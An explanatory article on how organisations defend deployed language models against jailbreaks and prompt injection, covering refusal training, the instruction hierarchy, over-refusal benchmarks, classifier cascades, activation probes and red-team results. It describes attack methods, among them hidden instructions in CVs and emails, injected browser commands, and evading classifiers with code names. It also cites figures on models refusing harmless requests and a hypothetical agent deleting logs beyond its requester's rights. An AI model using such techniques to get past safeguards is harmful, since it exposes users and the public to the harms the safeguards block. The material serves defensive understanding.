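# How organisations protect deployed AI systems against jailbreaks and prompt injection

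## What are prompt-level attacks, and what can they do to a deployed system?

A prompt-level attack tries to subvert an AI system using only the text, images or other content that its model reads. The attacker does not alter the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or break into the servers that run it. They may need only to type a message or publish a web page that the system later opens. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. In prompt injection, text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's or the user's.

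Prompt-level attacks target large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and a growing range of office software, search tools and coding assistants. The organisations that defend these models are providers, which train them or serve them to others, and deployers, which build them into products or workflows. Some companies do both.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 ranking of risks to LLM applications, for the third year running. The ranking reflects expert concern more than recorded losses. The number of recorded incidents is still relatively low, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

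### How an application assembles a prompt

An LLM takes a text called the prompt, computes which token is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. A token may be a whole word or part of one. Anything an application's developers want the model to take into account has to be in the prompt.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a tool that scores job applications. The developer writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that tells the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A recruiter may add a message, such as a request to give weight to language skills. The software then fetches the candidate's CV and adds it to the end of the prompt. The prompt now contains text from a stranger alongside text from the developer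 and the recruiter, whom the system has reason to trust.

Developers seldom join these pieces by hand. They supply a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as "system", "user" or "assistant", and a template converts the list into one sequence, with special tokens marking where each turn begins. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* notes that the chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". The special tokens work only because the model saw them in training. Two models built from the same base model may use different tokens, and using the wrong set makes the answers much worse. If the software omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The role labels strongly influence what text the model produces next, but the model has no separate mechanism that enforces them.

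Outside content takes up more of the prompt than it used to. Early systems held a conversation between one person and one AI, according to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, but a conversation today may include material from many sources. Many applications search a document store or the web and insert what they find into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An agent, a system in which a model plans steps and acts through tools, can add even more. The model writes a request in a set format (a tool call), and ordinary software carries it out and appends the result to the prompt before the model continues. After twenty such steps, the prompt may hold one short request from the user and many pages that neither the user nor the developer has seen.

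### Who attacks, and who suffers

A jailbreak comes from the user. Providers train models to decline certain requests, such as for help with a biological weapon, and may add software that blocks such answers. To get the answer anyway, a user rewords or disguises the request until the model complies. The user gets what they wanted, and the people at risk are members of the public who had no part in the conversation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this aim "misuse enablement" in its catalogue of attacks on AI. It treats this category as specific to generative models and lists it alongside the older aims of disrupting a system, corrupting its output and extracting private information.

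Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets the deployer's instructions. A customer might try to make a shop's chatbot reveal its system prompt, disclose records that the software supplied only for the model's use, or misuse a connected tool. These attacks harm the deployer or its other customers.

Indirect prompt injection comes from someone outside the conversation. In the NCSC example, a candidate, who needs no account on the recruiter's system, hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the application for interview. The recruiter submits the file in good faith, the software pastes it into the prompt, and the model may treat the hidden text as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and several test applications. Any outside content a system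 takes in can carry such text, including emails, web pages, shared documents and code from public repositories. NIST notes that in many of these cases the victim is the model's own user.

A jailbreak asks for something objectionable in itself, so a safeguard can look for objectionable content, but an injected instruction may be ordinary. For example, a stranger's email might try to steal the March invoices by asking the system to forward them to a certain address. The mailbox's owner could routinely make the same request, and only the source distinguishes the two. A provider can also suspend the account of a persistent jailbreaker, but someone who plants instructions in a web page may not have an account.

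People use the terms loosely. Willison (2024), a software developer who has written about the subject since 2022, complains that people often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Willison also objected when an earlier edition of the NIST catalogue classed jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition places both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under a wider heading, "direct prompting attacks". The two attacks can overlap, since an attacker who plants a document may use jailbreak techniques in it to get past the model's training. Anyone comparing success rates from different studies should check which attack the researchers measured.

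### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers tend to find the CV trick familiar because it resembles SQL injection, a flaw that is nearly thirty years old. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives the example of a program that looks up an account balance by adding whatever name the visitor typed to the end of a partly written command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database executes it, and in bad cases the visitor can read or change everything stored there.

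Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer writes the entire command in advance, with a placeholder for the name, and the program passes the name to the database separately, after the command is fixed. If a visitor types SQL, the database looks for a customer whose name is exactly that text, and presumably finds none. This works for every possible input, including tricks nobody has invented yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

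NIST draws the parallel, and attributes many weaknesses of LLM applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. David C also sees the resemblance but calls the comparison dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix. An LLM has no placeholder for data, so the scoring instruction and the CV are both tokens in one sequence, and the model computes the next token from all of them.

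A developer also couldn't stop the CV from influencing the output, because the score is supposed to depend on its contents. The problem is harder for an assistant that handles email, because its owner may well want it to act on what an email says, for example by moving a meeting when a colleague asks for a later time. A rule against acting on anything in an email would protect the owner but make the assistant much less useful.

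Developers can still mark outside content with delimiters, labels or a written warning to the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats these as useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary. One reason is that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even when its label identifies a different speaker, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). Filtering out telltale phrases is not enough either, because a plausible message has no fixed wording to search for. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion that human fraudsters use.

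Some researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model itself. In tests on single exchanges, *ASIDE* (2025), one such proposal, improved resistance to both direct and indirect injections. The lower failure rate is useful, but it is not a guarantee like the one parameterised queries offer against SQL injection.

The history of SQL injection also shows that developers do not always use a complete fix when one exists. David C describes the flaw as now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches forced better habits. But CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, complained in a joint alert with the FBI that manufacturers were still shipping products with the flaw some two decades after the remedies became widely known. They cited a recent attack through file-transfer software that had affected thousands of organisations. Perhaps for this reason,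 OWASP recommends not only parameterised queries but also least privilege, which means giving each database account only the access its task requires. Unlike parameterised queries, least privilege also applies to language models.

### The confused deputy

David C instead prefers to compare it to a "confused deputy", a privileged system that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them. The phrase dates from 1988, when the computer architect Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

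Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler had its own permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

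Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. Every line of its code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy's remedy was the "capability", an object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file couldn't supply one for it.

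An LLM with access to a mailbox is in much the same position as the compiler, because it holds the owner's authority over the mailbox and takes in text from anyone who knows the owner's address. David C argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but that an LLM is "inherently confusable". On this view, a designer should expect some attacks to succeed, make them less likely, and limit what a successful one can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the residual risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool.

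The person who misuses an agent's permissions can be an insider. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches on company devices and has broad permission to change files. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its own permissions allow the deletion and the system doesn't check whether the employee's do.

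### From a bad answer to an unauthorised action

What an attack can do depends on what the system can access. If the recruitment tool only returns a score, a successful injection gets a weak candidate an interview, which is unfair to the others but easy to correct. Other text-only failures are worse. NIST lists false summaries, suppressed sources, recommendations of fraudulent products and links to counterfeit login pages, all of which reach a user who trusts the assistant. A jailbreak can do all its harm through text, since a model needs no connected tools to give dangerous instructions.

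If the tool can also search all past applications to compare candidates, other people's personal data can enter the prompt, and an attacker can hide an instruction in a CV to reveal it. To leak the data, the attacker also needs a way to send it out, such as an outgoing email or a request to a website they control. Researchers have demonstrated such leaks from systems that could read private files and contact outside addresses. The guidance on prompt risks in the UK government's *AI Insights* series warns that internal systems are vulnerable as well as public chatbots.

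The third step is to let the tool act, for example by sending emails, changing records or booking interviews. A hidden sentence could now make it reject every rival candidate. Fortune (2025) describes a similar risk in AI web browsers, where invisible text on a page might lead an agent to share a user's emails or drain a bank account. It also quotes OpenAI's view that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". An agent that can both read and send email could pass the injected text on to everyone in the address book, as a computer worm does. To estimate the stakes, David C suggests asking what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the tools connected to the model.

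The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. Its owners granted this access at the start to save trouble and never reviewed it. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the power to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice. The scenario combines shortcuts that are common in ordinary IT. OWASP's 2026 ranking reflects the same concern. According to SC Media, it puts prompt injection first, leaks of sensitive information second, and "excessive agency", meaning more power than the task calls for, third.

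### Who can put which safeguards in place

The provider decides how to train the model, can screen its inputs and outputs, and can close accounts. The deployer decides which documents enter the prompt, which tools the model can call, and which actions need a person's approval. NIST points out that a weakness in one widely used model can affect a great many products. Each product also adds exposures of its own. The maker of the recruitment tool usually cannot retrain the model, and the provider may not know that the CVs come from strangers or that the tool can send email.

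Between them they can draw on these kinds of safeguard:

- refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests
- classifiers, separate models or probes that score requests and answers and can block them
- methods that detect injected instructions or mark outside content before the model acts on it
- least privilege and human approval, which limit what the system can reach or do alone
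- deterministic controls, rules that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs
- tests in which people or programs attack the system on the organisation's behalf
- monitoring and incident response, for the attacks that get through

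## How far can an organisation rely on a model's training to refuse?

Every organisation that uses a model relies to some extent on the refusal training that comes with it. This training stops most harmful requests that people make openly, but it is weaker against someone who disguises the request or keeps trying.

### How providers teach a model to refuse

After its first phase of training, an LLM will continue almost any text, including a request for a bomb recipe. Providers change this with supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests, pair each one with the answer they want (a refusal, if the request is harmful), and adjust the model's weights to make that answer more likely.

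The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a request, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they would prefer. It can then grade far more answers than people could read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model that follows written principles does much of the judging.

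Either way, the model has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Engineers first train a model to be helpful, without any safety data. They then put the relevant safety policy into the prompt, let the model reason about it and answer, and filter out poor results. Next they delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so it learns to recall and apply the policy unaided. Finally, a reward model with access to the policy grades further answers. OpenAI reported that o1, its first model trained this way, avoided harmful answers better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

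The model still had to choose between complying and refusing, and that choice could depend on how a request was worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same details about igniting pyrotechnics. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

Their alternative is to grade the answer rather than the request. Each answer gets a score s for safety, from 0 for a serious breach of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and a score h for helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s. A complete set of dangerous instructions might have h = 1 and s = 0, so its reward is 0. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, so its reward is 0.6. A bare refusal has a high s but a low h, so its reward is low.

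OpenAI used this method, which it calls safe-completion, for GPT-5. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5's reasoning model gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI also trained a pair that differed only in training method. In that comparison, the gain was mostly in helpfulness. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

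### Training a model to rank its sources

Refusal training of this kind does little against an instruction that would be fine from the right person, such as the request to forward the March invoices. Providers therefore also train models to prioritise instructions from some sources over others. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argued that many attacks worked because models often gave a developer's system prompt no more weight than text from strangers.

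OpenAI now ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and finally tool outputs, which include web pages and emails. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule formally. The model considers instructions in order of rank, and each one narrows the set of acceptable answers to those that also satisfy it. If none of the remaining answers satisfies an instruction, the model ignores that instruction. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no answer satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request. It would still follow a request to reply in French, because that doesn't conflict with the system message.

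Read literally, the rule settles only explicit conflicts between instructions. If nobody has told an email assistant not to forward invoices, a stranger's email asking for them doesn't contradict any higher-priority instruction. The model has to infer that the mailbox's owner would object.

Guo and colleagues' training exercises each contain a simple high-ranking instruction, a blank space for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks whether the answer obeyed the instruction. An attacking model fills the blank by testing a message on the model in training and revising it based on the results, up to a fixed number of tries. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and the program's checks determine its reward. The attacks get harder as the model improves. The researchers used programs as graders because a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of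 a grader that is itself a model.

A model could also score well by refusing everything that mentions a password. To prevent this, the researchers added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model's average helpfulness on safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Resistance to a fixed set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%, but on a public benchmark it rose only from 88% to 91%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, so the perfect score on the fixed set overstated the model's resistance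 to determined people. Retraining slightly reduced quality in ordinary chat, where the model's win rate against o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

Other models follow the ranking much less well. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on direct conflicts between instructions from different roles, and found some that obeyed the higher-ranking instruction less than 18% of the time. The ranking is also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn fewer than five fixed levels, and that nobody knows whether they can generalise to many more. For example, an email from the finance director and one from a stranger both get the same rank because they reach the model as tool output, although the owner would treat them very differently.

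### What refusal stops, and what it misses

Most attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to make the assistant send secret information from a conversation to a third party. In March 2026 the company reported that most of the attempts it knew of failed because safety training made the model refuse. This is some of the best evidence that training matters outside the laboratory, though OpenAI gave no figures. OpenAI also can't count thefts that nobody noticed, so training may fail more often than the company's records suggest.

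Tests that use only openly harmful requests overstate a model's safety even more. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that in tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under attack.

One reason for such gaps is that safety training covers only a sample of what people can type. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued this in 2023, about models that are now several generations old. As *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises their argument, a model gains its general abilities from a vast amount of text and its safety behaviour from far less, so it may understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues called this "mismatched generalisation".

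Even newer models that refuse a request in chat do not always refuse it when they control a robot, according to *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026). The study used small samples and only one wording for each task, so the size of the difference in refusal rates is uncertain. The models may also have noticed that they were being tested, which would make them refuse more often than in real use.

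Refusal training can miss whole subjects. According to NIST, the UK and US government testing bodies found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. A deployer who needs a model to refuse requests in a particular field has to test it in that field.

Research on the inner workings of models suggests that refusal can depend on a small part of the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews work that traced the safety behaviour of Meta's Llama models to 50 attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. In another study it cites, as few as 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the safety effect. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small group of heads in reasoning models suppresses refusal, and that disabling them made the models refuse more. An attacker who can only send text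 cannot disable components directly, but a behaviour that depends on so few of them may be easier for an unusual input to disrupt. The 2025 study also used its finding to select the training examples on which refusal was most likely to collapse, which improved safety with less training.

Wei and colleagues also identified a conflict between two training objectives, since providers train the same model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. An attacker can frame a harmful request so that the model follows its training to be helpful instead of its training to refuse. Training on more examples of refusal can make refusal more likely, but it cannot remove the conflict from a product whose purpose is to follow instructions.

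A model cannot verify who is asking, even when a user claims to work in a hospital. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can type the same question, and Yuan and colleagues note that most high-risk biology questions have both legitimate and harmful uses. A deployer may know more about its users. A hospital that has checked its staff's credentials can say so in the system prompt, and hierarchy training should make the model give that statement more weight than a user's own claim. The safeguard then depends on how well the hospital checks credentials.

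### What stricter refusal costs

A provider can train a model to refuse more readily, but the model will then also refuse more legitimate questions. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on weapons, political violence and crime, measures both effects. Experts wrote adversarial prompts and paired each with a harmless one on a similar topic. For every adversarial prompt, judges answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains usable harmful information, and the average share of "yes" answers is the model's risk score. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

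Older models show a trade-off between lower risk and fewer refusals of harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13.0 and refused 21.1% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 scored 74.4 and refused 0.5%. Better training can improve both figures at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 30.4 for risk and refused 13.2% of harmless prompts, while the later Claude Opus 4, with reasoning switched on, scored 24.8 and refused 1.9%.

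For the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 13.4, Scale AI lists only the risk score, so readers cannot tell how often these models refuse legitimate requests. The scoring also favours models behind a strict filter. If the provider's software blocks a harmful prompt, the model gets a perfect score for that prompt, and if the software blocks a harmless one, Scale AI does not count it as a refusal.

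Providers are still adjusting how readily their models refuse from one release to the next. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but Anthropic found that it handled single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. A deployer that upgrades may therefore find that the new model refuses some of its staff's usual questions, or answers requests that the old one declined.

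Deployers have some influence over how a model handles harmful requests. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled such requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than when developers accessed it directly without a system prompt. A developer who builds on a model without adding safety instructions cannot assume it will behave as it does on the provider's website.

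### When the attacker can try again

Success rates for a single attempt can make a model look safer than it is, because most attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of one in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a success rate of about one in 100,000 per attempt.

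Real attempts are not independent. The table compares the formula's predictions with measurements from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Guo and colleagues' tests with paid attackers.

| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
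| Claude Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini after hierarchy training, human attackers | 0.4% | about 52 on average | 19% | 11.7% |

The measured figures are all lower than the formula predicts, probably because some targets are much harder than others. If attacks succeed 1% of the time on a tenth of an organisation's tasks and never on the rest, the average is still one success per 1,000 attempts. But after 1,000 attempts on each task, the attacker will have broken almost all of the weak tenth, so the overall figure is 10%, not the 63% the formula predicts. The average therefore understates the risk to the weak tasks. Difficulty can vary widely even for the same model. When Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed in all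 200 attempts.

Attack attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. People and attacking models can both learn from failed attempts. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against a fixed version of their improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate started low and rose during training. A formula based on the first day's success rate would have underestimated the danger. An attacker can also reuse an attack that works. If 1,000 employees have the same assistant and receive the same malicious email, nearly all the assistants may resist it or nearly all may fail, so the organisation can't treat them as 1,000 independent risks.

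Suspending persistent jailbreakers limits how many attempts they get. But someone preparing a prompt injection can often practise on their own copy of the product and send the victim only the injection that worked.

### Is the weakness permanent?

David C, of the NCSC, argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated because an LLM has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but says that relying on this will not always be feasible or cost-effective.

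The two sides disagree less than these statements suggest. OpenAI itself has called a complete solution unlikely. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its AI browser, it also acknowledged that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. Neither side promises a guarantee, but they still disagree about how rare successful attacks can become, and therefore about how much an organisation can safely leave to the model.

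The NCSC's argument is a strong reason to doubt that training can guarantee refusal. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) supports it by showing that a message is not inherently an instruction or data. The same email can be just information under one user request but imply under another that the assistant should share a confidential project's details. No label attached to the email in advance could be right in both cases. But the lack of a built-in boundary doesn't determine how often attacks will succeed, since people have no separate channel for instructions either, and many still learn to spot a forged invoice.

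Attack success rates have fallen quickly. In May 2026, attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent about 31% of the time without added safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Two months later, The Decoder reported that browser attacks on Opus 5 had failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between the two models. Training had more left to offer than the NCSC's argument might suggest. But the browser result concerns Anthropic's own software, so training may not explain all of it. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero successful attacks would be statistically compatible with a weakness in about 2% of cases.

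OpenAI's prediction is harder to check because the company gives no data on how often human agents fall for the same tricks. More capable models also make better attackers. For Atlas, OpenAI trained a model to find injections by trying them on a simulated browser agent and reading the agent's private reasoning. One attack made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the browser agent against these attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users. The company hopes that greater computing power and access to its own models' reasoning will keep it ahead of outsiders. That advantage may last, but it depends on the provider continuing this work.

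"Better than a human" would also be a lower standard than it sounds, because a model could be harder to fool than a person on each attempt and still lose more money over a year. An injection that works on a popular model may work on every copy until the provider changes the model, whereas a fraudster who deceives one clerk still has to deceive the next, who may be warier.

How far an organisation should rely on training depends on how much harm one successful attack would do. A recruiter may tolerate an occasional manipulated CV score if a person reviews every score. For an agent that issues refunds, OpenAI advises adding the controls that a human in the same job would have, such as a limit on the refund amount.

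## How do classifiers screen requests and answers for dangerous content?

Providers add classifiers that can block dangerous answers, such as instructions for a chemical weapon, even when the model would give them. A refund limit caps what an attacker can gain from a manipulated refund agent, but no similar limit can cap the harm from such instructions. Anthropic has published the design and test results of two generations of its classifier system, Constitutional Classifiers.

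### From written rules to a trained classifier

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what the classifier should allow and block. The example rules on chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) allow explanations of household chemicals and school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The list of permitted topics keeps the classifier from flagging everything that mentions chemistry.

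Anthropic generates training examples from these rules. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals. Other programs translate and reword the examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifier depends less on particular phrases. Engineers add harmless requests from contractors and fine-tune a language model on all of these examples. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

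The 2025 system used an input classifier to check the prompt and an output classifier to check the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the software cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. Users therefore didn't have to wait for a check of the whole answer, but the software couldn't take back text they had already seen. During testing, a bug released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the bug.

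### How well the 2025 system worked

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means asking people to attack a system on its owner's behalf. They gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A single jailbreak had to get answers to all ten questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none of their 113 reports met the standard. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the test showed only that a filter too strict for practical use could resist these attacks.

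Replaying some of the participants' prompts gives an idea of each layer's effect. A model with no safety training gave a sufficiently detailed answer about 16% of the time, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

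In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak this kind of system for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but by the end four participants had answers to all eight questions, one of them through what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers. They could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to judge the chemistry without help. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a provider facing a real attack could be repairing the weakness.

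### Reading the answer together with the request

Later tests showed that attackers could disguise a request and its answer so that neither looked harmful on its own. For example, an answer that uses a code name for a chemical may look harmless without the prompt that defined the code name. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt, then keeps scoring the answer in the context of that prompt as the model writes.

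The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the earlier pair because a larger model had to read every answer. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. If the smaller classifier flags a harmless exchange, this uses extra computing but does not cause a refusal, so the researchers can set it to flag far more exchanges than they want to block.

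This arrangement, called a cascade, sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. Together with newer models and more efficient software, it cut compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used. The screening classifier used a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one but processed ten times as many exchanges, so it accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. Any further saving had to come from a screening classifier that used less compute.

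### Probes that read the model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. It normally discards them after use. A linear probe reuses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list W, sums the results, and adds a constant b. Training sets W and b. The function σ then turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 3 gives about 0.95, and −3 gives about 0.05.

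A single odd token can produce a high score by chance, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged scores over 16 tokens in training and used a running average in live operation. Their training labels applied to whole exchanges, not to individual tokens. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, so training the probe to score every token in them as harmful would lead it to give ordinary openings high scores. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe already scored highest. These tend to be the harmful part of a harmful exchange and are the most likely false alarms in a harmless one.

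Running a probe takes very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Probes also tend to make different mistakes from separate classifiers, so combining the two catches more attacks than either does alone. In the final system, a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then blocks an exchange if the weighted sum of the two raw scores (0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier) is too high. During a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, so the second check cleared more than 99% of the exchanges the probe had escalated. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional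 Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% more computation.

### What the red-teaming showed

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with paid red-teamers, who had eight target questions and could earn up to $35,000. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of key details. They called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

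| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Classifier computing (2025 design = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

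The reduction in computation is much more certain than the safety ranking. Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which is too few to give a precise rate. If that system had been as weak as the separate classifiers, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. There is stronger evidence that reading whole exchanges helps. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries combined, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. Even this comparison is rough, because the guarded models differed and the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards during testing.

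The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025. The researchers' rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073%, and the drop from that figure is about a third. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

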